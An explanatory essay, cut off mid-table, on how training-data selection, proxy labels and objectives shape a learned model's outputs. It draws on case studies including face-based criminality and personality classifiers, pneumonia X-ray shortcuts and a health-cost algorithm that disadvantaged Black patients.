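# Whether a Learned Model's Outputs Can Be Trusted Without Knowing Its Training Data and Objective

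## Training data, objectives and the senses of bias

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. To build a spam filter, a developer collects emails that people have already sorted, rather than writing rules for recognising spam, and runs a procedure that adjusts the program until it mostly sorts them the same way. The result is a learned model, a function that uses many adjustable numbers (its parameters) to turn an input into an output such as a category, a score or a passage of text. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and some courts use them to estimate who will commit another offence before trial.

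A learned model's outputs depend on its training data and its objective, which the developer chooses before anyone uses the model. The training data are the examples from which the training procedure sets the model's parameters. The objective is the quantity that the procedure maximizes or minimizes, such as the approval of human raters or prediction error. People who receive the outputs rarely helped choose either, and often they cannot find out what the developer chose. Whether they can still have good reason to believe an output depends on how the examples and the objective affect it.

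### From collected examples to an output

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a useful example because its history is documented. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes how its creators took nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, searched for them on search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, and kept the results as candidates. This was the selection, the process that decides which cases enter a dataset. A photograph could get in only if somebody had put it online and a search had returned it for that noun. Over several years, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries, hired through the online labour market Mechanical Turk, decided whether each candidate showed the thing in question. Their decisions became the labels, the answers attached to the examples. The workers accepted or rejected the noun used in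 the search instead of naming the pictures themselves.

Researchers who say they trained a model on ImageNet usually mean a subset of 1,000 categories from a 2012 competition. Of these categories, 118 are dog breeds and only three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

Next comes the objective. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives the standard form. A loss function puts a number on each possible mistake. In the simplest version a wrong category costs 1 and a right one costs 0. For a model f and n labelled examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the objective is the average loss:

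R_S[f] = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Training makes this number as small as it can. In practice, developers seldom minimise the count of mistakes directly, because doing so is computationally intractable even for simple models. So even here the objective is a proxy for what people want. Developers minimise a smoother quantity and hope that the number of mistakes falls with it.

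Each training step picks a labelled photograph at random, compares the model's output with the label, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that photograph. A correction for one photograph can worsen the output for another, so training repeats this step a very large number of times.

Once trained, the model may well return the exact breed for a new photograph of a husky, but it cannot return the right answer for a photograph of a nurse, because "nurse" is not among the 1,000 categories. The difference comes from the list of categories, not from the photographs. Someone drew up that list for a competition, for reasons that, according to *Datasets*, are not entirely clear.

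A language model goes through the same stages with different material. Its developers collect a corpus, a very large body of text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the loss is small if it assigned a high probability to the one that came next. The text itself provides the labels, so developers do not need to hire people to write them at this stage. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and then on rewards, which may come from human raters, a second model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Training favors true statements only to the extent that they are common in the corpus, raters prefer them, or a check tests for them.

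### Generalisation, held-out tests and the target population

A model that merely stored its training photographs with their labels would have an average loss of zero on them but be useless for labelling new ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares two students who prepare for an exam with past papers. One memorises every answer, while the other has a poor memory but picks up patterns and gets 90% right. The first student would do better if the exam reused old questions, but only the second could work out answers to new ones.

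Generalisation is success on cases outside the training data. Write R[f] for the average loss over the whole population from which the examples came. Then

R[f] = R_S[f] + (R[f] − R_S[f])

which is trivially true but separates two problems. Training lowers R_S[f]. The quantity in brackets, the generalisation gap, measures how much worse the model does on fresh cases than on its training examples, and a low training loss does not guarantee that it is small.

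Developers therefore hold out part of the collected examples as a test set, train the model on the rest, and count its mistakes on the test set. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey for philosophers, warn that developers who use the same examples both to choose a model and to evaluate it will tend to overestimate its performance. Strictly, a test set is valid for only one use. Sampling theory then determines how strong a guarantee it gives. More basically, the three authors question whether unseen test data exist at all for language models when the training corpus includes virtually the whole internet.

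Held-out examples also come from the same collection as the training examples, so they may not represent the target population, which is the set of cases the user wants the model to get right. TIMIT, an early speech dataset, contains 630 speakers, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Of the 630 speakers, 578 were White and eleven were Black women. A speech recogniser's high accuracy on held-out TIMIT speakers would therefore give a buyer almost no evidence about how it handles Black women's voices.

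The way data is split into training and test sets can change what a test score measures. In the original version of one well-known set of handwritten digits, the training digits came from two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. The researchers who turned it into MNIST, for many years a standard benchmark, mixed the two sources and split them again. A score on the original version measured how well a model trained on the employees' handwriting could read the students', while a score on MNIST measures how well a model reads new digits from the same mixture it was trained on.

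The target population may itself result from selection. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that a court's model applies to people whom the police have arrested. A model can therefore pass every test on that population even if the arrests were unfair.

### Why examples alone never settle a new case

Even if the training examples come from the right population and every label is correct, they do not determine the answer for any case outside them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, show why with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Suppose the training data cover six of them, and none was tasty. The other two could both be tasty, or neither, or only the first, or only the second, and all four possibilities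 fit the data equally well. Whatever a learning procedure predicts for these two bowls, it is entirely right in one of the four possibilities, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. Averaged over the four, every procedure is wrong half the time, even one that predicts the opposite of what the data suggest.

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s, and Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that reading, and their objection seems right. The averaging gives every conceivable pattern of labels the same weight. This assumes that the bowls already tasted carry no information about the others, and in such a world nobody could learn anything. The theorems still support a narrower claim, that no procedure working from data alone does well in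 every possible world, so each one relies on assumptions that the data did not supply. These assumptions are called inductive bias, and here the word "bias" implies no fault. They can be modest. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a preference for simple patterns is enough wherever the true pattern is simple.

In the oatmeal case, such a preference leads to the prediction that the last two bowls will also disappoint, which is reasonable but not certain. Even with a complete list of a model's training examples, a user could not work out what the model returns on a new case, because the output also depends on the kind of function the developer chose and how the training procedure searched for it.

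### Statistical bias, discriminatory bias and noise

Apart from this technical use, "bias" has two common meanings that are easy to swap mid-argument. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, describes debates between AI researchers and scholars of AI's social effects as acrimonious and full of equivocation.

A small example shows how the senses of bias differ. Four essays, two by students from group A and two by students from group B, each deserve 60 marks. Three examiners mark every essay twice, without remembering the first mark.

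| Examiner | Marks for each group A essay | Marks for each group B essay | Average error | Gap between groups | Gap between two markings of one essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65, 65 | 65, 65 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 65, 65 | 55, 55 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Erratic | 50, 70 | 50, 70 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The generous examiner has a statistical bias, which is an average error in one direction. The partial examiner has a discriminatory bias, which means treating one group worse than another, or making larger errors about it, when the two are alike in the relevant respects. This examiner's average error over all the essays is zero, so a check for statistical bias that ignored the groups would find nothing. The erratic examiner is noisy, which means that judgments of the same case vary when they should agree.

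*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) observes that statistical bias can arise without prejudice or discriminatory intent. US law recognises discrimination both in treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait and in applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a group.

Noise is detected differently from both biases, because one can see it without knowing the correct answer. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the scatter of the holes is visible but their distance from the bull's-eye is not. An examiner who gives the same essay 50 and then 70 has made at least one mistake, whatever the essay deserves. They cite software developers whose estimates of the time for the same task, made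 on two separate days, differed by 71% on average, and a study of randomly assigned asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Kahneman told an interviewer in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* that a single judgment cannot reveal noise, so detecting it takes a set of judgments.

A program that always gives the same essay the same mark has no noise in this sense. (Language models that choose their words partly at random do have some.) The program's consistency is easy to confirm, but it doesn't show whether the program resembles the generous examiner, the partial one, or neither.

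Accuracy does not rule out discrimination either. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes a hypothetical employer who has a perfect estimate of the hours each applicant will work over the next five years and hires everyone above a threshold. This rule puts people who are likely to take parental leave at a disadvantage, even though the company offers that leave as a benefit and its use should not count against anyone. Whether the rule is discriminatory depends on which differences between applicants count as relevant, and test data cannot settle that. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly criticizes definitions of bias as departure from the truth for leaving out discriminatory impact.

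*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) divides the gap that an algorithm produces between two groups into the parts due to the choice of inputs, the choice of outcome measure and the training procedure, plus a remainder, which is the difference between the groups in the outcome that matters. The remainder may also reflect injustice, but the algorithm's design does not cause it.

### Following the world and following the training

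A similar distinction applies to a single output. The output depends on the relevant fact if it would change when the fact changed but the data selection, labels and objective stayed the same. It depends on the training if it would change when any of those three changed but the fact stayed the same.

Grote and colleagues recount a much-discussed model for telling wolves from huskies that relied on snow in the background. Given a photograph of a wolf in snow, the model correctly returns "wolf", but a model that uses snow alone would still return "wolf" if a husky took the wolf's place. If the training data had instead shown huskies in snow and wolves on grass, the model would return "husky" for the original photograph. Its output depends on the background and the training data rather than on the animal, so its correct answer is much like a lucky guess, which can be true without being knowledge.

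Many outputs depend on both the input and the training data. If a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 12%, that figure might rise if the applicant lost their job, and it might also have been higher if the lender had trained the model on loans from a recession.

Holding the selection and labels fixed means holding fixed the method people use to produce them, not every entry. If the capital of France were Lyon, the same method of collecting web pages would have gathered pages that name Lyon, and a language model would presumably answer "Lyon". Its actual answer, "Paris", follows the world through the training text. If the test allowed any change to the training, every output would follow the training, because scrambled labels would ruin any model. The test is informative when the imagined changes are ones that another competent developer might have made, such as using records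 from a different year, other annotators or another loss function.

Anyone who can submit photographs to the model can test it with a different animal against the same snowy background. Finding out how different training data would have changed the model requires retraining it, or at least an account of what data the developer used, how people selected and labelled the data, and what the training objective was.

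### Trusting one output, an average, or every case

How much a user has to know also depends on what the user intends to rely on. A school that wants the average mark of a large year group can use the erratic examiner, whose errors cancel out, but not the generous one, because averaging doesn't remove a constant error of five marks.

A student who wants to know whether a particular mark is right needs something else, because every mark from the erratic examiner is wrong by ten. A good score on a held-out test helps, but it gives the chance of a correct answer for a random case, and the user usually knows more about the case than that. *Datasets* gives figures for a simple model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model is right about 85% of the time overall and nearly 93% of the time for women. But almost all the women in the data earned less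 than the threshold, so a model that answered "less" for every woman would also score well, and would be wrong about every woman who earned more.

Trusting a model in every case is a much stronger commitment, because it means believing that the model never fails badly in the target population. One bad failure refutes this, but successes don't prove it while some cases remain untested, since the model could still fail badly on those.

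## How the selection of training data shows up in outputs

A developer can label every example correctly and still train a model that is wrong about the target population, because the way cases were selected can create a pattern in the data that the population doesn't have. A short probability calculation gives the size of this effect.

### The selection formula

Write x for what the model receives about a case, y for the correct answer, and "selected" for the event that the case entered the training data. A user wants P(y | x), the probability of the answer y among all cases in the target population that look like x. Training can only estimate P(y | x, selected), the same probability among the cases that someone collected. To connect the two, take the probability that a case which looks like x both has the answer y and enters the collection. There are two ways to write it:

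P(y | x) · P(selected | x, y) = P(selected | x) · P(y | x, selected)

Dividing both sides by P(selected | x) gives the selection formula:

P(y | x, selected) = P(y | x) · P(selected | x, y) / P(selected | x)

The fraction on the right is a selection factor. It compares how often cases with input x and answer y enter the data with how often cases with input x enter it, regardless of their answer.

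Suppose an online shop trains a model on customer reviews to predict whether a buyer will like a product. If older customers seldom write reviews, but do so equally often whether pleased or annoyed, the selection factor is 1. The model's predictions for older customers will be less precise because it has fewer examples of them, but they will not be biased toward either outcome. If annoyed customers of every age write more often than pleased ones, the factor for "dissatisfied" is above 1, and the model will predict too much dissatisfaction. Adding more reviews collected the same way will reduce the statistical uncertainty in its predictions but will not correct this bias.

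Photographs of faces give a starker example, because people choose which ones to publish. Suppose there are a million adults with one portrait each, and one in a hundred has a criminal conviction. Half of the people with convictions smile in their portraits, as do half of those without. A researcher takes 1,000 portraits of people without convictions from company websites. Companies prefer friendly pictures, so 80% of these show a smile. The police supply 1,000 portraits of people with convictions, and 20% of these show a smile.

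| | Population, smiling | Population, not smiling | Collection, smiling | Collection, not smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Not convicted | 495,000 | 495,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Share convicted | 1% | 1% | 20% | 80% |

The collection includes 4% of smiling people with convictions (200 of 5,000) and 0.2% of all smiling people (1,000 of 500,000), so the selection factor for smiling people with convictions is 20. It includes 16% of unsmiling people with convictions and 0.2% of all unsmiling people, which gives a factor of 80. The formula multiplies the true conviction rate of 1% by these factors, giving the 20% and 80% in the bottom row.

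A model that uses only the mouth and returns "convicted" whenever it detects no smile is correct for about 80% of the collection. It is also correct for about 80% of any photographs the researcher holds out for testing, because those came from the same websites and police files. Among the million adults, it flags half of the people with convictions and half of the people without, which is no better than chance. A pattern like this, or like the snow behind the wolves, is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the collected data but not in the target population.

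Someone who knew the selection rates could correct for them by weighting each photograph in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A photograph of an unsmiling convicted person, with a 16% chance of selection, would then count a quarter as much as one of a smiling convicted person, with a 4% chance. But nobody can work out those rates from the collection alone, because it contains no record of the photographs that were left out. Weighting also can't make up for kinds of cases that had no chance of being selected.

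### Why more records do not help

Collecting more data does little to remove the effects of selection. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed this in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), using a mathematical identity for an average, such as the share of voters who support a candidate.

Let G be the quantity of interest for each person in the population. Let R be 1 for people whose answer someone recorded and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the recorded share of the population. The average of G among recorded people equals the population average of R·G divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G gives the error:

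error = (average of R·G − f × average of G) / f

The top line is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ multiplied by the standard deviation of each. A variable that is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of √(f(1−f)). With σ for the standard deviation of G, the error becomes

error = ρ · √((1−f)/f) · σ

If f, the recorded share of the population, is 1%, then √((1 − f)/f) is about 9.95, so a correlation of only 0.005 produces an error of about 0.05σ. This holds whether the recorded 1% is ten thousand people or ten million, because the square root depends only on f. A simple random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m, so a sample of about 400 would have the same typical error.

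A small difference in response rates is enough to produce a correlation of 0.005 between answering a survey and supporting a candidate. Suppose half the electorate supports the candidate, and 1.05% of supporters answer but only 0.95% of opponents do. The survey will then show 52.5% support. Meng estimated a correlation of about this size from a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, where people who intended to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report it. With a correlation of that size, 2.3 million answers, from 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample.

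The identity also applies to test scores. If G is a model's loss on each case, the identity gives the gap between the average loss in the collection and in the population. Millions of held-out records make the first average very precise but don't reduce the gap. Recording most of the population would reduce it, as would choosing cases at random, which brings ρ close to zero. ρ can't be calculated from the records alone, since it depends on people who are not in them.

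### Faces and criminal convictions

The smiling portraits are a simplified version of a real study. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) asked whether a program could tell criminals from other people by their faces. In the nineteenth century, the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso had similarly claimed that criminals could be recognized by their physical features, an idea criminologists later abandoned.

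Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no facial hair, scars or other markings. They gathered 1,126 of these from the web with an automatic search tool. The men in them ranged from waiters and truck drivers to lawyers and professors, and roughly half had university degrees. The remaining 730 photographs showed the criminals. Chinese police authorities had published 330 of them as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. (The paper then counts 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, which makes 771.)

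The two researchers cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, removed the background, and converted it to a small grey image with standardised brightness. They trained four kinds of classifier (models that sort inputs into categories). They divided the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The best classifier, a neural network, was right 89.51% of the time. Always answering "not a criminal" would have been right 61% of the time, because that was the share of non-criminals in the collection.

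Wu and Zhang also looked for facial measurements that separated the groups. On average, the criminals' upper lips were 23.4% more curved, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were 5.6% closer together. They concluded that the results supported automated inference of criminality from faces and wrote that a classifier, unlike a human judge, has no biases.

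Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, needed no analysis of the classifiers to dispute this. It starts from where the photographs came from. Companies and individuals put pictures on websites to make a good impression, while nobody chooses an ID photograph held by the police for that purpose. When a person smiles, the corners of the mouth move apart and the upper lip straightens, which would produce both of the differences around the mouth. In the six sample photographs that Wu and Zhang printed, the three criminals frown or scowl and the three non-criminals smile faintly. The averaged faces in the paper show the same contrast. (The case study adds that juries' reactions to a face may affect who gets convicted in the first place.)

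The smile hypothesis fits the evidence well, but it rests on six photographs and some composites, and it does not account for the distance between the eyes. Wu and Zhang disputed it in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2017), saying they had controlled for expressions such as smiling and sadness, though not for faint differences such as relaxed versus strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composite faces of non-criminals, only somewhat more relaxed faces, and Wu and Zhang suggested that culture might explain the disagreement. They also said that the police photographs were ordinary government ID pictures, not mugshots, and that most of the web photographs were official portraits taken by employers, not selfies. They had cropped the pictures to the face, so white collars could not have shown which group a photograph belonged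 to.

They also conceded that they had no data on the men's social and economic status, and they suspected that controlling for it would lower the accuracy. They said it was a serious oversight to treat a court conviction as the truth about a person, and they opposed any practical use of the method.

The selection problem is the same whether the difference was a smile or a relaxed face. A man posing for his law firm's website may well be more at ease than a man sitting for an identity card, and either way the classifier would be responding to the occasion of the photo. One of Wu and Zhang's checks fits this reading. They photographed ten male students four times each in different surroundings, and the classifiers' results were consistent with a probability of just over 83%. Some classifications therefore changed between photos of the same student, whose criminal record had not changed, although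 Wu and Zhang took the result as a sign of robustness.

*When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes a similar check on a commercial app marketed as able to read character. When the writer smiled, with the same clothes, background and lighting, the app switched the writer's animal from a bear to a horse and assigned a different temperament.

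### What random labels can rule out

Critics had also raised the possibility of overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training examples that do not recur in new ones. The worry was reasonable, since there were fewer than two thousand photographs. In response, Wu and Zhang randomly relabeled the same faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal" and repeated the whole experiment, and average accuracy fell to 48%.

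Random labels contain no pattern that carries over from one face to another, so a classifier trained on them can only memorise them, and memorising them does not help with new photographs. If the testing procedure had rewarded memorisation, for instance because test photographs had slipped into the training set, this classifier would have scored well too. It did not, so the 89.51% score reflects a real regularity in the collection.

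In the original data, every photograph labelled "criminal" came from the police and every other photograph came from the web. Shuffling the labels broke their link to both the men's records and the sources of the photographs. Accuracy would therefore fall to about 50% whether the classifier had recognised criminals or sources, so the result gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Wu and Zhang wrote that only the "intrinsic separability" of the two sets could explain the jump in accuracy from random to true labels. That is correct about the photographs, but it doesn't establish whether the men differ.

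A later version of the paper, printed with Wu and Zhang's reply, added a test for traces of particular cameras. When they added random visual noise to the photographs, the network's accuracy fell from 89.51% to 76.88% at the highest noise level. Classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth lost much less accuracy. This is decent evidence against camera traces, but it doesn't rule out facial expressions, which remain visible through such noise and, in the case of a smile, change the positions of the mouth corners.

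To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train the same classifiers to tell government ID photographs of men without convictions from web portraits of men without convictions. High accuracy would show that a difference in source is enough for the classifiers to tell the photographs apart. The existing data allowed a rougher test, because the 330 wanted notices and the 400 pictures from the city police both show criminals. If a classifier could tell those apart, either the sources must leave traces in a cropped grey face or the two groups of offenders must differ in some other way.

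### From accuracy to the share of correct alarms

Suppose the classifier's accuracy did carry over to the general public, and that it flags 90% of offenders and clears 90% of everyone else in a population where 1% are offenders. Of 10,000 people, 100 are offenders, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged, about 8%, are offenders.

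Wu and Zhang did a similar sum themselves to calm alarm about their work. They took a true positive rate of 89%, a false positive rate of 7% and a crime rate of 0.36%, and found that a man whom the classifier flags has a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. (A country's crime rate is not quite the share of its men who are criminals, but the point stands.)

This is also an effect of selection. Criminals made up 39% of the collection because the researchers sought them out. With the same two error rates, about 89% of the men flagged within the collection would be criminals. A buyer who expected 89% of alarms to be correct in ordinary use would be wrong by a factor of about twenty, even if the classifier had relied only on facial structure. Anyone who knows the true base rate can easily correct this error, unlike one caused by a shortcut.

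### Faces photographed under the same conditions

The obvious way to fix the flaw in Wu and Zhang's collection is to take all the photographs oneself. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang did this with 591 people recruited at a private US university for *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation* (2023). The participants wore a black T-shirt, removed jewellery and make-up, shaved off facial hair, pulled back their hair, and looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. They also filled in a questionnaire that placed them on a scale from conservative to liberal.

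The researchers then used a face-recognition network that its developers had trained on 3.3 million images to identify individuals. It turns each face into 256 numbers. The researchers removed from the political scores whatever age, gender and ethnicity could predict, then fitted a linear formula to predict what remained from the 256 numbers. They predicted each participant's score with a formula fitted to everyone else. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was r = .22, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. That is enough to correctly pick the more liberal of two randomly chosen people about 57% of the time.

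According to the paper's summary, human raters reached r = .21, but Kosinski and colleagues averaged the judgments of between one and fifteen raters for each face, and fewer faces had enough ratings as that number rose.

| Raters averaged per face | Faces with enough ratings | Correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | .02 |
| 8 | 375 | .10 |
| 11 | 145 | .21 |
| 12 | 94 | .16 |
| 15 | 16 | .00 |

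The .21 is the highest of fifteen results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from .05 to .36. A single rater did no better than chance. Averaging raters' judgments helps at first, as expected if individual judgments are mostly noise with a little signal. Still, the study doesn't support the claim that a person looking at one of these faces matches the algorithm.

Kosinski's earlier work with a million social-media photographs had reached r = .38. Some of the drop to .22 probably comes from taking away people's control over how they present themselves, and some from training on far fewer faces, so we cannot tell from the drop how much of the .38 came from shortcuts. The remaining correlation is weak but harder to dismiss than the result on criminals, because the study standardized expression, grooming and lighting, and estimates of facial expression from separate software did not predict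 the scores.

Kosinski and colleagues controlled how participants were photographed, but their sample was still skewed. The average participant was 22 years old, and of the 589 who gave a party affiliation, 341 were Democrats and 49 Republicans. The researchers therefore applied their formula for predicting political orientation from faces to official portraits of 3,401 politicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, where its correlation with party was .13. Because the formula came from expressionless faces, it could not have learned that one side smiles more. But the researchers themselves object to earlier studies of politicians because voters on the left and right may prefer different-looking candidates, and that objection applies to this test as well.

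A stable link between faces and politics would not show that political views are inborn. Kosinski and colleagues list several possible explanations for such a link, including how others treat a person with a certain kind of face, and the effects of diet, health and sunlight on the skin.

### Predicting pay and measuring personality

In a newer study, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) return to photographs that people chose for themselves, in far greater numbers. They used portraits of 96,000 graduates of US business schools to score each person on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the five traits that personality psychologists use most. They report that these scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predict a graduate's school rank, pay and career moves, and that people earn more in occupations that suit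 their traits.

In a 2025 draft, Guenzel and colleagues used photographs from LinkedIn. They sorted graduates by how "desirable" their combination of five scores was, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. Pay in the first job after graduation was 8.4% higher for men in the top fifth and 11.8% higher for women. Adjusting for race, attractiveness, age, features of the image and the school reduced the gaps to 4.3% and 4.7%. They acknowledge that most of the variation remains unexplained. On their own, the five scores account for about 0.1% of the variation in school rank among men and 1.2% among women.

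The pay figures behind these gaps are estimates. Revelio Labs, a data company, estimates each person's pay from facts such as job title, employer, location and seniority. The scores therefore predict what kind of job a graduate takes, but cannot show whether one of two people with the same title, employer and experience earns more.

The other is how the study defines a desirable personality. The authors weight the five traits by how well each predicts pay in the same sample, so the top fifth will earn more than the bottom fifth even if the traits are irrelevant to pay. In a subsample of 217 women from leading schools, the gap is 15.5%, although none of the five traits is statistically significantly linked to pay. In the full sample, extraversion is clearly significant for both sexes, so chance doesn't fully explain the gap there.

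Even if the scores predicted pay well, that would not show that they measure personality. They could predict pay just as well by picking up looks that employers favour, or family wealth that shows in teeth, clothes or the quality of the portrait. Gizmodo's *We’re Doing AI Phrenology Again* objects that none of the graduates took a personality test that the scores could be checked against. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary* replies that the network had learned from a separate group of people who supplied photographs and completed such tests.

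In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues trained the original network on photographs and questionnaires from 12,447 volunteers. Its developers later enlarged the sample to about 128,000. On volunteers held out for testing, the correlation between predicted and self-reported traits ranged from .14 to .36. This is some evidence that the scores track personality in people from the same collection as the training examples. Kachur and colleagues said they could not attribute the result to facial structure alone. They proposed treating a photograph that someone chooses to submit as behaviour, with clues in it beyond the face.

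Guenzel and colleagues compared personality scores from two photographs of each of 273 graduates, a LinkedIn portrait and a school directory photograph taken on average eight years earlier. The scores agreed fairly well. In laboratory pictures that showed each person both smiling and neutral, the scores varied much less within a person than between people. The researchers also adjusted for smiling, glasses, blur and signs of digital editing. These checks make it unlikely that the model detects only smiles, but they do not separate personality from other things that stay the same for years, such as bone structure, skin or social background.

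The scores also seem to follow a different pattern in the new population. Among Kachur and colleagues' male volunteers, agreeableness and conscientiousness had a correlation of .41 in the questionnaires and .55 in the network's predictions. Among the male business graduates, the predicted traits have a correlation of −.30. For women, the correlation is positive in both groups. Perhaps business schools select an unusual mixture of men, or men pose differently for LinkedIn, or the updated network differs from the published one. Guenzel and colleagues received their scores through an online interface, and it is hard to decide between these explanations without questionnaires from at least some of the graduates.

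The paper does not recommend the method for hiring. It calls inferring personality from faces statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", because people can hardly change the features the method uses. The researchers say they studied it because employers may adopt it anyway. Gizmodo's reporter was unimpressed that they had built the demonstration after reaching that view. This ethical dispute is separate from the question of what the scores measure. A few hundred personality tests would do more to answer that question than another hundred thousand portraits.

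### Chest X-rays from another hospital

Medical researchers have been able to test a suspected shortcut directly on cases from elsewhere, which researchers in the face studies mostly could not do. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used about 158,000 X-rays from three US institutions. They trained a neural network on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept the images from the third, a hospital network in Indiana, for an outside test.

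The measure of success was the chance that the network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. This was 93% on held-out images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but 82% on the Indiana images.

The likely reason is that pneumonia was much more common at one training site than the other, appearing in about 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 86% on the pooled test. A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right more than 99.9% of the time, so signs of the hospital probably served as a misleading cue, like the missing smile.

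The researchers then deliberately varied the selection. They drew some subsets in which pneumonia was equally common at both training sites and others in which it was ten times as common at one site as at the other. The tenfold difference raised the score on held-out images from the training sites but brought no such gain on images from Indiana. This is much better evidence that the selection affected the outputs than a drop in accuracy alone, which could have come from differences in patients or equipment.

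Some networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays had the same fault. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks whose training images of infected patients came from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, as with the police photographs and company portraits. The networks appeared accurate on held-out images but did much worse on images from new hospitals. Some relied on marks outside the lungs, such as the text that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray.

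Developers can remove a known shortcut, but the fix may not carry over to new settings. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that networks for diagnosing disease use signs of a patient's race, sex and age as shortcuts. Corrections narrowed the resulting gaps between groups on data from the original hospitals, but the models that did best there were often not the fairest at new sites. The fairest models at those sites tended to have internal representations that carried the least demographic information.

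## How labels and training objectives shape outputs

Even a model trained on a random sample of the target population can mislead its users, because it learns to predict the label in the records, and they may care about something else. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, hospitals record what each patient cost last year but have no single number for how much care each patient needed, so cost might be used as a proxy for need.

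### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose who gets one. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these tools using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as data on patients' later health.

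The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically nominated for the programme patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Clinical measurements also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the two groups' costs were about the same, so the algorithm was predicting its label, cost, well for both. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

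Cost did not reflect need equally for Black and White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

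A proxy label does not always cause this kind of harm. If every patient received 80% of the care they needed, costs would understate need but still rank patients correctly. But if one patient receives all the care they need and an equally sick patient receives 80%, even a perfect prediction of cost will rank the second patient lower. A proxy label can distort a ranking when the gap between the label and the real quantity differs among the people being compared.

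To measure the effect of the label, the researchers used a random two-thirds of the data to train three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the highest-scoring 3% of patients in the remaining third.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
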